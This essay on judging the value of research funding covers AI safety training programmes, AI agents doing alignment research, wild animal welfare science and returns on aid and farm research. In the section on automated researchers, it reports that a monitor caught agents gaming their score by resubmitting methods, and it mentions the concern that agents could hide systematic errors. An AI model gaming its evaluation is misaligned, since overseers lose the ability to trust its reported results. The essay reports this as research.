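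A comparison with rejected applicants would help, and MATS has the records to make one. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 600 reached the last stage, where mentors ranked them and made about 120 offers. Applicants just below the offer line closely resemble those just above it, so a difference in their careers two years later would mostly be due to the programme. Some rejected applicants would join another fellowship instead, but a funder should care about how much the programme adds compared with that alternative. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 80% in the share working on safety, the comparison needs about 135 people on each side of the line, which means pooling several cohorts. As a precedent in medical research, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) examines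 the later publications and research income of British applicants.

### Coefficient Giving's case for capacity-building

Coefficient Giving calls this kind of grantmaking capacity-building, and its team for global catastrophic risks gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal, a member of that team, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that someone who spends a little time bringing an equally able friend into the field for life nearly doubles their own contribution. Bergal adds that many recent hires at research and policy organisations would do more good by founding or joining capacity-building groups.

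The multiplier works only if careers are easy to influence. Bergal's evidence for this is testimonials and a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked without prompting for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named something the team had funded, and a quarter named a university group. This is better evidence than a programme's survey of its own alumni, because respondents could name anything, including a partner or curiosity. But the survey reached only people in the field or close to it, so it can't show how many people attended a university group and then chose other work, or how many of those who named a group would have entered the field without it.

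Readers of the post raised two objections relevant to the QARY. One thought that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' own research ability. Another replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and most comes from helping others understand the situation. If so, the argument for capacity-building still holds, but the QARY measures the wrong thing. Bergal responded to the concern about time by saying that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved.

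The other objection was that training programmes also supply staff to companies building more powerful AI. CAIS's examples give work outside safety a relevance of zero, but the right figure may be negative for some jobs. A commenter citing MATS's career data put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to those in jobs advancing AI capabilities at 8 to 1. At that ratio, the programme does net good unless a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The commenter thought the harm was far smaller than the good, because so many people already work on capabilities.

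### A research year when agents do some of the research

CAIS's models assume that only people do research, which stopped being true of part of the field in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described alignment research as short of researchers rather than ideas, and set AI agents to work on one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by using the weaker supervisor. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including model training.

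A larger test followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents ten known faults to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private data. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, read its scores on several public benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A check rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the best method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

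Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no difference to their results.

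Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. A researcher allowed 150 attempts would do better but cost far more. Excluding computing, the researchers cost $150 an hour and the agents about $4.

These prices limit how much some research years are worth. At $22 an hour, the 2,000 hours in a QARY cost $44,000, and matching the hours of all 600 technical researchers would cost about $26 million a year, a fraction of what Coefficient Giving's team gave away in 2025. If a training programme adds a year of proposing and testing fixes for a measurable fault, that year is worth no more than it would cost to have agents do the same work.

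The ceiling does not apply to work that has no score to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research is of this kind, and that agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, leading a company to release a dangerous system it believes is safe. Even in the August study, where scoring was automatic, a monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

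Choosing what to work on is another task without a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and treated experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers. The best model agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and nearly all the models were statistically close to guessing.

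The human figure is also open to doubt. Before they discussed the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only judgements that followed a discussion, that the researcher felt strongly about, and that separated the two proposals by at least two points out of five. A commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Researchers' judgement may be better than the models', but it is not very reliable on ordinary proposals.

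When models write proposals themselves, they do better at finding a direction than at planning the work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models, based on literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Resemblance to human papers is a questionable standard, since a better idea would count as a miss, but expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals were AI-written gave the lowest marks to those that resembled no human paper.

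A funder can put this into CAIS's formula by splitting the research year into work that agents can do and work that they can't. Suppose agents can do 60% of a researcher's work, and the other 40% is choosing problems, building benchmarks and checking results. If progress needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, a researcher who hands over the 60% produces 2.5 times as much, and a programme that trains such people is worth 2.5 times its old estimate. A programme whose graduates can do only the 60% is worth what it would cost to have agents do their work. CAIS's input for ability would then have to measure judgement, which MATS's selection formula measures only indirectly. For applicants to MATS's empirical track, the formula gives half the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution (engineering and mathematics) and 15% to soft skills.

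Even with CAIS's steep discount, a programme's value also depends on how soon its participants start research. If agents made all human research worthless five years from now, someone who starts today would keep 67% of their discounted research years. The undergraduates in the simple example, who start in two years, would keep 49%, and a high school student who starts in eight would keep nothing. Atlas's 4.7 research years per $1 million would therefore fall almost to zero, while a programme for working researchers would lose only a third of its value.

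## Judging a field that has no product yet: wild animal welfare science

When CAIS modelled training programmes for AI safety, the field already had employers who hired the graduates, but Wild Animal Initiative (WAI), a US nonprofit founded in 2019, is trying to create a new field, wild animal welfare science. Trillions of animals live in the wild, and many die young from hunger, disease or predators. WAI wants scientists to find out how good or bad those lives are and what people could safely do to improve them. Ecologists mostly study populations, and welfare scientists mostly study captive animals, so in 2019 very few researchers worked on these questions.

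### What Wild Animal Initiative pays for

WAI makes grants to academic researchers, runs its own studies, and recruits scientists through conferences, workshops and an online community. Between 2023 and late 2025 it granted $4.7 million to 72 projects. One group is testing whether the temperature of a bird's eye, measured with a thermal camera, indicates how well the bird is doing. Another is trying to measure the stress hormone cortisol in a mammal's hair from a distance.

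Much of the money goes to measurement because nobody can show that an intervention helped wild animals without a way to measure their welfare. Counting survivors is not enough because an animal saved from one cause of death may soon die of another, which ecologists call compensatory mortality, and the intervention may harm other species.

Luke Hecht, WAI's science director, divides its work into three phases in *WAI is starting phase 3 of field-building* (2026). From 2019 to 2023, WAI asked ecologists and welfare scientists to try working on wild animal welfare and funded varied projects. From 2023, it pushed applicants to study abundant, neglected species and the more serious causes of suffering. In the third phase, now starting, it wants projects that build on each other, and it is replacing its old grants with a progression of four grant types.

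| Grant | Upper limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | $30,000 | Find a possible sign of welfare in a little-studied species |
| Validation | $200,000 | Test whether the sign really tracks welfare |
| Welfare ecology | $200,000 | Measure how food, disease and other conditions affect welfare in one ecosystem |
| Intervention (from 2027) | Not announced | Try out a way of helping the animals in the field |

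Hecht's example of a seed project comes from rescuing injured garden snails, whose eye-stalk posture seems to vary with circumstances. A small study could check whether it varies with parasites or competition. For better-known species, researchers can skip the early stages. Hecht expects most programmes to need several welfare ecology projects before they are ready for an intervention grant.

This ladder takes a long time to climb. Projects start months after the award, wait for field seasons and then go through academic publishing. Most of the projects WAI has funded have not published their results. If each rung takes three years, a programme that wins a seed grant in late 2026 will finish its first intervention trial in about 2038. If the median date for transformative AI is 2035, a result that far off keeps about 40% of its value. WAI plans to require grantees to commit to a publication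 date, which could shorten the wait.

### The 2025 review

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, renewed its recommendation of WAI in November 2025. *Wild Animal Initiative* (2025) explains the decision and estimates what WAI produces for each $1 million. The middle column divides the money among all three programmes as WAI does. The last column assumes all of it goes to the programme responsible for the output.

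| Output | Per $1 million across WAI | Per $1 million in that programme |
|---|---|---|
| Completed projects by grantees | 5 | 8 |
| Papers by grantees | 4 | 7 |
| Newly validated measures of welfare | 1 | 1 |
| New members of the research community | 50 | 214 |
| People trained in the subject's concepts and methods | 28 | 119 |
| University courses that add the subject | 0.3 | 1 |
| Completed in-house projects | 2 | 10 |
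| In-house papers | 2 | 8 |

ACE usually estimates the suffering-adjusted days (SADs) that a charity averts per dollar. One SAD is roughly a day of intense pain for one animal. ACE gave no such estimate for WAI because the route from a paper to a better life for an animal is long and indirect, and the key numbers in that estimate would be guesses.

ACE built a speculative model of WAI's cost-effectiveness. For each kind of output, its staff considered questions such as how abundant the animals in a study were and how severely they suffered. They then chose ranges for inputs such as how much one influential paper might speed up the field. They ran the model many times with conservative and optimistic assumptions, and WAI looked plausibly competitive with ACE's other recommended charities even on the conservative ones. ACE gave the result only limited weight and relied more on the logic of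 WAI's strategy.

There is little evidence for that logic. ACE found no robust studies of whether building an academic field works, so it relied on expert opinion, case studies and reasoning, and it had time to examine only some of the assumptions. It was strongly convinced that WAI's grants give the subject credibility, but only moderately convinced that the research itself, or the events, would have the effects WAI hopes for. WAI's staff have validated two measures of welfare and nearly finished a third, but ACE found no evidence that many researchers use them.

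In *Considered Charities 2025*, ACE listed WAI's plan to speed up the development of a rodent contraceptive as one of its deciding points. ACE thought this was particularly tractable and likely to help many animals in the short or medium term, so it gave some weight to a possible product even in a review of field-building.

### The same evaluator's figures for shrimp

Shrimp Welfare Project, founded in 2021, helps animals directly. It gives electrical stunners to shrimp producers who agree to stun at least 120 million shrimps a year, so that the shrimps do not suffocate or die in ice slurry. It also persuades British supermarkets to require stunning, and in India it removes sludge from the ponds of farmers who agree to stock fewer shrimps.

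In *Shrimp Welfare Project* (2025), ACE estimated that a dollar averts 48 SADs when spent on stunning and 729 when spent on pond cleaning. It also estimated that a dollar of stunning spares about 10,000 shrimps a worse death, so each shrimp gains the equivalent of about seven minutes without intense pain (48 ÷ 10,000 of a day). By the time of the review, the charity had delivered eight stunners and signed agreements for 17, which would cover about 3.3 billion shrimps a year.

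These figures are less certain than they look, and ACE gave them only moderate weight. Its published range for stunning, 43 to 53, is narrow mainly because it treated the suffering prevented per shrimp as known. Scientists are still studying how well the stunners work on farms, and a farmer who uses one badly could increase the pain. In India, lower stocking density could explain the gains that the charity attributes to cleaner ponds. Nobody is certain that shrimps can suffer. However, a donor can visit a farm and see whether the stunner is running.

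Shrimp Welfare Project's figures provide a benchmark for WAI. Hecht has estimated that wild animal welfare science could support itself after five more years at $5 million a year, or ten at $3 million, for a total of $25 million to $30 million. Spending $30 million on shrimp stunning would avert 1.44 billion SADs by ACE's figure. If WAI has a 10% chance of producing a field that works and brings the benefits forward by five years, Coefficient Giving's usual assumption for research, the field would have to avert 1.44 billion ÷ (0.1 × 5) = 2.9 billion SADs a year to match stunning. With three trillion wild animals, that means sparing one animal in a thousand a day of intense pain each year. If the chance were 1%, the field would have to spare one in a hundred. Matching pond cleaning at a 10% chance would require sparing about 15 in a thousand.

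A model like ACE's will tend to favour WAI because there are so many wild animals that even a small chance of helping a tiny share of them is worth a great deal. ACE was right to give the result little weight. My calculation also omits what governments and landowners would spend to carry out an intervention. The interventions closest to use would reach far fewer than one wild animal in a thousand. Rodent contraception, for example, might reach a few hundred million animals, or about one in ten thousand.

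There is no newer review of either charity. ACE's recommendations last two years, and Mak (2026), in *Announcing the Charities Under Evaluation in 2026*, names six other charities for this year's round. ACE left out a charity whose recommendation was expiring, partly because it now wants more measurable changes in outcomes from charities that work in unpredictable environments. Papers and new courses may therefore count for less when ACE next evaluates WAI.

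### Seven years without a helped animal

In November 2025 a critic published *Wild Animal Initiative: When does research become impact?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to give effectively. The critic supported the cause but had found no intervention, policy or measurable gain in welfare that had come from WAI's research. They asked when WAI expected the first such result, what would make it move to applied work, and what would show that its strategy was failing.

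Cameron Meyer Shorb, WAI's executive director, replied that WAI's record of implementing no interventions would be extremely disappointing if it had been trying to implement them. He said it was instead trying to build a self-sustaining academic field, since advocates could achieve little until scientists knew how to measure welfare across very different animals and predict how interventions would affect other species.

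Meyer Shorb nonetheless gave two timelines. Within one to two years, the researchers testing eye temperature might be able to tell people how to arrange a garden so that birds enjoy it more. They have over ten years of data from 54 garden-like sites where they varied feeders, fences and hedges. Within four to seven years, cities and farms might have a rodent contraceptive to use instead of anticoagulant poisons, which kill slowly and painfully. The compounds work in the laboratory but have repeatedly failed in field pilots, so WAI wants to hold a contest with a prize for developing a product that works.

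The critic thought a study of bird feeders was out of proportion to the millions spent, and noted that the contraceptive needed money, a successful contest and a marketable product. By a rough calculation, the contest could still be a reasonable bet. WAI estimated that it would cost up to $240,000 to plan and $1 million to $3 million to run. If the contraceptive spared 100 million rodents a year three days of intense pain each, and the contest brought it forward by three years, a successful contest would avert 900 million SADs. Spending the maximum of $3.24 million on stunning shrimps would avert about 156 million, so the contest breaks even if its chance of success is 17%. Discounting a six-year wait at 4% a year, with a 5% yearly chance that AI overtakes the work, raises this to about 30%. Pond cleaning would be more cost-effective than the contest even if the contest were certain to succeed.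 The figures for rodents are my assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the cost of bringing the product to market.

On the question of stopping, Hecht said WAI would regard the field as self-sustaining when it had at least two of a regular conference, a dedicated journal and a professional society, and when most of its funding, more than $1 million a year, came from elsewhere. Hecht thought the institutions could be in place within five years and the whole process would take 15 to 20 years, including the six already past, instead of the usual 50 to 80. This implies a speed-up of at least 30 years, whereas Coefficient Giving usually allows two to seven. Using 30 years in the calculation above, the field would need to help only one wild animal in about 6,000.

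Meyer Shorb named several things that would show field-building to be the wrong strategy, the most plausible being that AI changes research so much that academia becomes irrelevant. WAI also tracks whether the field is growing. But the critic most wanted to know whether the field will lead to real change for animals, and Meyer Shorb expected little evidence on that for at least five more years. At Hecht's budgets, donors would spend $15 million to $25 million before finding out.

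The dispute resumed in 2026, when Hecht described the third phase and acknowledged that WAI did not yet have the measures and ecological knowledge to test any intervention. The same critic, who now counted seven years, asked when donors should stop. Hecht replied that it depended on how much a person valued the goal. Someone who cared only about the most obvious harms people do to wild animals should probably not pay for field-building, but someone who wanted to help wild fish and invertebrates could hardly avoid it.

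The critic's best point was that scientists already study bird botulism, wildlife contraception and fish welfare, so donors could pay directly for interventions based on that knowledge. One example is the rodent contest, which would cost less than one year of WAI's budget. WAI's reply applies better to fish and insects, where nobody yet knows what to measure. A funder could reasonably pay for the contest without paying for the rest of the field.

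A former WAI employee defended field-building by citing their own work, a research programme they are designing in the hope of making rodent contraception cost-effective and scalable within five to eight years. They say the programme would be impossible without WAI's tools, ideas and researchers. This is only one person's testimony, but it describes the route from a field to an intervention that the critic wanted to see.

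The forecasts are mixed on whether the field is speeding up. One person who helped launch WAI in 2019 at first expected a large-scale intervention worth getting excited about to be more than 50 years away, and now expects one within a few years. But Meyer Shorb's range for rodent contraception, counted from 2025, is 2029 to 2032, while the former employee's, counted from 2026, is 2031 to 2034. The two may have had slightly different endpoints in mind, so this is only weak evidence that the date is slipping.

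### Side effects as a reason for research

The former employee's main argument was that direct work is also uncertain. If people eat less meat, farmers use land differently, which could help or harm billions of wild animals. One commenter calculated that if stunning shrimps moves even 0.04% of consumption to farmed fish, it changes the welfare of soil animals more than the welfare of the shrimps. That result depends on a debatable rule for comparing the welfare of animals with different numbers of neurons. Meyer Shorb also doubts that anyone knows whether the side effects of reducing factory farming are good or bad, but does not conclude that advocates should stop.

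If side effects matter this much, research on them could be very valuable, because it would bear on nearly every decision about helping animals. But Hecht expects that the science will need advances in several areas before it can meaningfully take soil invertebrates into account, so such research can't help a donor choosing between shrimp stunning and WAI this year. The uncertainty about side effects lowers confidence in stunning, and WAI has no way to resolve it soon.

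WAI's own interventions have the same problem. Hecht points out that somebody would have to find out which invertebrates eat the crumbs of contraceptive bait that rats leave behind. Hecht would allow limited interventions before scientists have answered all such questions, because people will learn from the interventions. This is sensible, but it is also a reason to go ahead with stunning.

### The comparison with cultivated meat

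The former employee asked why the critic supported cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells), since donors had spent millions on that too without helping animals yet. The critic answered that the product exists. People tasted the first burger in about 2013, when it was crude and extremely expensive. Effective altruist donors began funding the work seriously in 2016 or 2017. By 2026, regulators in several countries had approved cultivated products, and some had reached consumers. Nobody can yet make them cheaply at scale, and the former employee, who does not claim expertise, guessed that this was more than five years away.

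If a product already exists, that is a good reason to raise its estimated odds of success. Suppose an idea has to pass five steps: it works in principle, somebody makes a usable version, the cost falls far enough, people adopt it widely, and animals benefit overall. If each step has an even chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, an idea that has passed none of them has a 3% chance. Cultivated meat has passed two, so its chance is 12.5%. Rodent contraception has passed one, because the compounds work in the laboratory, so its chance is about 6%. On these illustrative odds, cultivated meat is only twice as likely to succeed as rodent contraception, the best wild animal project.

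A product also lets donors find out sooner if they were wrong. Donors to cultivated meat can track its production cost and scale each year and lower their estimate if progress stalls. WAI's donors have no comparable measure. But these measures can stay poor for years. Thirteen years after the first burger, nearly twice as long as WAI has existed, cultivated meat is still too expensive to replace many farmed animals.

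The critic counted it as an advantage that cultivated meat also appeals to people worried about the climate, food security and antibiotic resistance. This support raises the odds of success, but it also means other people might fund the work without the donor. If a donor brings cultivated meat forward by one year and an unproven wild animal intervention by four, the extra years offset the fourfold difference in odds (0.125 × 1 and 0.031 × 4 are both about 0.125). The comparison then depends on how many animals each would help and by how much, which is much harder to estimate for an intervention nobody has chosen.

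### Signs that a field is converging on interventions

In the 2026 exchange, the critic asked for evidence that the research was converging on interventions. That evidence would have to be something other than growth, since a field can gain conferences, courses and journals for decades without getting closer to anything a farmer or a city could use.

| Sign of convergence | Wild animal welfare science in late 2026 |
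|---|---|
| Projects build on earlier results | A handful do. One is using machine learning to scale up a behavioural test for wild fish that an earlier grant produced |
| Researchers elsewhere adopt the new measures | No evidence of wide use |
| Somebody tests an intervention in the field and measures welfare | Nearly. Researchers are deworming some wild mice, mainly to study parasites |
| Forecast dates hold or move closer | Mixed, as with rodent contraception |
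| Studies rule out interventions that don't work | Not yet. The former employee hopes to learn within three to five years whether preventing birds from hitting windows does more good than harm |
| Wildlife managers or governments change what they do | Not yet |
| Outsiders pay for the work | A little, but the field still depends almost entirely on WAI |

The field shows many other signs of growth. In 2025 WAI helped organise the annual meeting of Britain's Animal Welfare Research Network, and wild animals took up about a third of the programme. The journal *Integrative & Comparative Biology* has invited WAI's researchers to edit a special issue. Scotland's Rural College is developing a teaching module, and a group of grantees expects to open a research centre with some university money. These are real achievements for a subject that barely existed in 2019.

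Growth and convergence can also conflict. Hecht reports that many applicants want to skip validating a measure and go straight to more interesting questions. If WAI had kept funding whatever scientists found interesting, it would probably have gained more members but fewer usable measures. It now pays for validation separately and gives researchers who complete it an advantage in later grant applications. For its own research from 2027 to 2029, it plans to start with possible interventions and choose questions that several of them share.

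That plan is the best evidence that WAI is now aiming at interventions, but it has yet to be carried out, and the critic can fairly ask why it comes in year eight. Hecht answers that WAI had to start broadly to recruit scientists and earn their respect, and that a narrower start would have produced a few small interventions and a weaker field. Nobody can test this, because no second organisation began narrowly. The next phase is easier to judge. The garden advice for bird lovers is due by late 2027, and the first intervention grants should be under way by then. If WAI has no intervention trial running by 2029, its step-by-step approach will have failed at its purpose of leading to interventions.

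### Who pays for the field

Coefficient Giving used to provide about half of WAI's budget. In 2024 Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main source of money, told it to stop funding wild animal welfare. Meyer Shorb (2024) wrote in *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* that WAI's existing grant of $2 million a year would end in June 2026. The Navigation Fund, a newer foundation, made a non-binding promise to continue the funding until the end of that year, with about $1 million for WAI and about $200,000 a year for the Wild Animal Welfare Program at New York University. Meyer Shorb thought the fund was more likely than not to support WAI through 2027, but less likely than not through 2028.

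WAI considered cutting its budget by 40%, mostly by giving 50% to 80% less to academic researchers, but it did not cut that deeply. It budgeted about $3.8 million for 2025 and $4.1 million for 2026, and it won its first grants from foundations outside effective altruism. ACE found that WAI held more than two years' spending in reserve at the end of 2024. ACE's fund gave its ten recommended charities $1.9 million in February 2026, according to *Recommended Charity Fund* (2026). An equal share would be about $190,000, far less than the grant WAI lost.

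The exit is weak evidence about WAI's merits, because Good Ventures left several causes at once. But with fewer funders, a small donor's gift is more likely to pay for work that would not otherwise happen, although WAI's reserves make any single gift less urgent. While Coefficient Giving paid half of WAI's costs, a small gift might only have reduced what Coefficient Giving gave.

Donors can also ask how much more money the field could use. ACE thought WAI could make good use of $6.9 million a year in 2026 and 2027, about $3.1 million more than its expected revenue for 2025. WAI's first priority for the extra money would be a new fundraiser, followed by the rodent contest. For *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding*, Katz and colleagues (2026) asked WAI and four smaller groups how much they could use in 2027 beyond the money they already expected.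 The total was $3.16 million for strengthening their present strategies and $8.23 million for pursuing more ambitious ones.

Each of the five groups made its own estimate. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that ran the exercise, checked the method but not the figures, and its own animal welfare department was one of the groups. Two other groups declined to take part, so the true total could be higher. A commenter put current spending on the whole cause at about $5 million a year, so adding the upper figure would bring it to about $13 million. Another commenter, who was familiar with global health, thought few organisations could sensibly grow more than two- or threefold in a year, and wanted to see a couple of small practical successes first.

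The groups could count only activities at least 75% as effective per dollar as their best existing programme. This rule excludes work they think is much worse than what they already do, but a donor cannot use it to judge whether the best programme is good enough. ACE had tried to answer that question for WAI a year earlier and decided that it could not give a reliable figure.

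## Checking estimates against past results and correcting for optimism

Funders usually estimate the value of research before the results are known, often with numbers from people who want the project to go ahead. Even a careful funder that chooses the projects with the highest estimates will fund some whose estimates are high only by mistake. Funders can check their estimates against the returns from past research, including projects that failed. They can also use that record to lower new estimates, reducing the more uncertain ones by more.

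### Two funds that counted their failures

In 2010 USAID, then the US government's aid agency, set up Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) to pay for new ways of helping poor people. Its awards could be up to $100,000 for a pilot, $1 million for a test and $15 million for an expansion. Michael Kremer, an economist who helped found DIV, and three colleagues worked out what its first 43 awards, which supported 41 innovations, had returned by 2019.

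*Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (Kremer, 2023) describes how the team added up the benefits of a few projects that had reached many people and divided the total by the cost of the whole portfolio, including administration. The other projects counted as worth nothing, so the ratio should be a lower bound. *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, from the Center for Global Development, reports that nine of the 41 innovations had reached more than a million people, and that five of those had good enough data to value. The five produced $281 million in net benefits and the whole portfolio cost $16 million, a ratio of 17 to 1.

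Even among the five, the benefits were uneven. Chlorine dispensers, software for community health workers and digital attendance monitoring together produced about $247 million, cheap reading glasses produced $31.8 million, and stickers urging Kenyan minibus passengers to complain about bad driving produced $2.6 million. The largest award, $7.4 million to expand the dispensers, reached 2.2 million people, or 0.3 people per dollar, while the pilots and tests reached about eight per dollar.

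If Kremer's team overestimated dispenser use threefold, as GiveWell did, and the dispensers accounted for the whole $247 million, the ratio would still be about 7 to 1.

The rule for sharing credit matters more. For the glasses, DIV paid $430,000, or 5% of the money spent on developing and testing the idea, so the team credited it with 5% of the net benefits. The calculation subtracted the cost of distributing the glasses but gave the people who paid it no share of the gain. Coefficient Giving's estimate for the lead scanner is much stricter, crediting the scanner's developers with only 10% of the benefit. Under that rule, DIV's ratio would be 1.7 to 1.

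Kremer also says the method does not account for what would have happened without the grants. If each innovation's benefits grew steadily over eight years and would have started one year later without DIV, the grants caused 23% of the benefits before the cut-off, and the ratio is about 4 to 1. With a three-year delay, it is about 10 to 1. Kremer discloses that he is DIV's scientific director and helped develop some of the innovations.

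The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) applies a similar method to 38 innovations that the fund backed between 2015 and 2018. By the end of 2022, five of them had produced $5 in benefits for every dollar spent on the whole portfolio. One of the five, a programme of radio messages about family planning, accounted for $343 million of the $582 million in benefits that the fund credited to itself. Without it, the return would be about $2 per dollar. The radio figure depends on the money value assigned to preventing a mother's death and on the fund's judgement that the programme would have failed without its backers.

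The two ratios cannot rank the two funds, because a fund with a low floor may have a high true return. Their annual rates of return cannot rank them either, because an annual rate can be high when benefits arrive early, even if they are small. Duflo and Kremer (2023) put DIV's rate at more than 143%, while the Global Innovation Fund reports 199% with less than a third of DIV's ratio.

According to the Center for Global Development, DIV made 327 investments in its 14 years at USAID, so the 17 to 1 ratio covers a small early part of its work. Former leaders restarted DIV as an independent nonprofit in 2026 with $45 million from Coefficient Giving, according to the DIV Fund's *One of America's best foreign aid programs is back from the dead* (2026). The DIV Fund now gives an updated ratio of 39 to 1.

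Both funds mostly backed ideas close to practical use, and they counted benefits within four to nine years of the grant. Their results are a poor guide to research whose benefits take twenty years to appear.

### Farm research and health research

The CGIAR, a network of international centres for farm research, has a much longer record. It was founded in 1971, though its first four centres are older, and it helped bring about the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops through poor countries. Its past spending, compounded forward at 5% a year, comes to about $60 billion. Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020), in *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research*, estimated its return in three ways.

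After 203 published estimates were converted into benefit-cost ratios on a common basis, their median was 9.5, while a few enormous estimates raised the mean to 26.3. A regression that allowed for differences between studies gave a ratio of about 10. This method can't correct for the choice of what to study, and almost all the estimates concern crops.

Alston and colleagues used a method similar to Kremer's. They compared the benefits of nine large crop projects, $1,783 billion up to 2020, with everything the CGIAR spent from 1960 to 2010. If the CGIAR gets all the credit, the ratio is 30 to 1. But national research agencies did much of the work, and the CGIAR accounts for only about 2% of the $2,628 billion that it and those agencies spent. Many studies give the CGIAR half the credit, which Alston and colleagues thought adventurous. With a quarter of the credit, the ratio is 7.5 to 1. Comparing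 the nine projects' benefits with the whole $2,628 billion gives 0.7 to 1, which is certainly too low, because that money paid for thousands of projects.

Finally, they valued all the growth in farm productivity in developing countries since 1961 and credited half of it to public research. With a 5% discount rate and a ten-year gap between the last spending and the last benefits, this gave a ratio of about 8 to 1. They concluded that the true ratio was around 10 to 1, generally between 5 and 15.

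Their figures leave out the gains to farmers in rich countries, who also use CGIAR wheat and rice. But an earlier review by Alston and others found that studies of farm research tend to overstate its returns. The SoAR Foundation paid for this study and hoped to encourage donors as far as the evidence allowed. The ratio is also an average over fifty years. Alston and colleagues see no sign of diminishing returns, but if progress follows the logarithmic rule, the next dollar will do less than the average one did.

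The health gains alone from British heart disease research returned a comparable 9% a year, with a 17-year lag. If all the benefit arrived after 17 years, it would be worth about 1.9 times the cost at a 5% discount rate (1.09¹⁷ ÷ 1.05¹⁷). These patients were in a rich country, where saving a life usually costs far more than in a poor one.

Counting only the products that worked is especially misleading in global health. The malaria vaccine RTS,S cost more than $550 million to develop. If full use prevents 45,000 deaths a year, and the money brought the vaccine forward by five years, development cost about $2,400 per death prevented. Including one failed programme of the same size raises the figure to $4,900, compared with about $4,100 for the Congo nets. Neither vaccine figure includes the cost of the doses.

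| Portfolio | Costs counted | Benefits counted | Ratio | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIV, first awards | All 41 innovations | Five innovations, to 2019 | 17 | What would have happened without DIV |
| Global Innovation Fund, 2015–18 | All 38 innovations | Five innovations, to 2022 | 5 | Later benefits |
| CGIAR, 1960–2010 | Every centre | A quarter of the gains from nine projects, to 2020 | 7.5 | Gains in rich countries |
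| British heart research | The whole programme | Health gains, with a 17-year lag | About 2 | Wider economic gains |

### Famous successes

Supporters of hits-based giving usually argue from individual successes. Holden Karnofsky, writing for Open Philanthropy in 2016, cited the Rockefeller Foundation's farm research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Coefficient Giving's current version of the argument adds the March of Dimes, a charity that funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine despite scientists' doubts.

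It also adds a success of its own. In 2017 it began funding David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which wanted to design proteins with machine learning and had trouble finding steady support. The laboratory built ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, two tools that protein designers now rely on, and Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. This is a scientific success, but nobody has yet shown how much the work will improve health.

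Coefficient Giving also admits failures, such as its pandemic advocacy and, so far, gene drives. Lists of successes and failures leave out how much money went into each, which is what a funder most needs to know.

The claims for the successes also need checking. Karnofsky's source for the Green Revolution is a Wikipedia article that credits it with saving over a billion people from starvation. If the CGIAR's entire $60 billion had saved those lives, each would have cost $60, making the research about 70 times as cost-effective as the Congo nets. The economists' ratio of 10 to 1 gives a much lower figure. If the people who gained lived on $800 a year, it comes to about 600x in Coefficient Giving's units, a sixth of the nets' 3,600x. Part of the gap arises because the economists valued extra food at its market price and didn't count deaths. The rest arises because the larger claim assumes that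 nobody else would have bred better wheat and rice in time.

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded. Good Ventures' *Swinging for the Fences* took many of its examples from a casebook by Joel Fleishman, which Open Philanthropy describes as covering "100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives" since 1900. A book of successes doesn't show how often foundations succeed. If a hit returns 100 times its cost and other grants return nothing, a portfolio with one hit in ten grants returns 10 times its cost. With one hit in a hundred, the portfolio only breaks even, but the casebook would look the same.

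Karnofsky acknowledged the problem in a footnote, but replied that his examples did not come from a huge field, because each donor would already have been on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. This helps if somebody drew up the list before the success, but people remember McCormick as prominent largely because of the pill. The reply also leaves out how many grants each donor made.

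Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, proposed testing hits-based giving by adding up the good done by the biggest hits of the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000, then dividing by all the money those foundations spent. If the result matched GiveDirectly's, Wildeford would be fairly convinced. He offered $1,500 for the work, then $2,000, and found a volunteer. The project ended in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000. The DIV and CGIAR studies are the nearest substitutes, but each covers only one institution.

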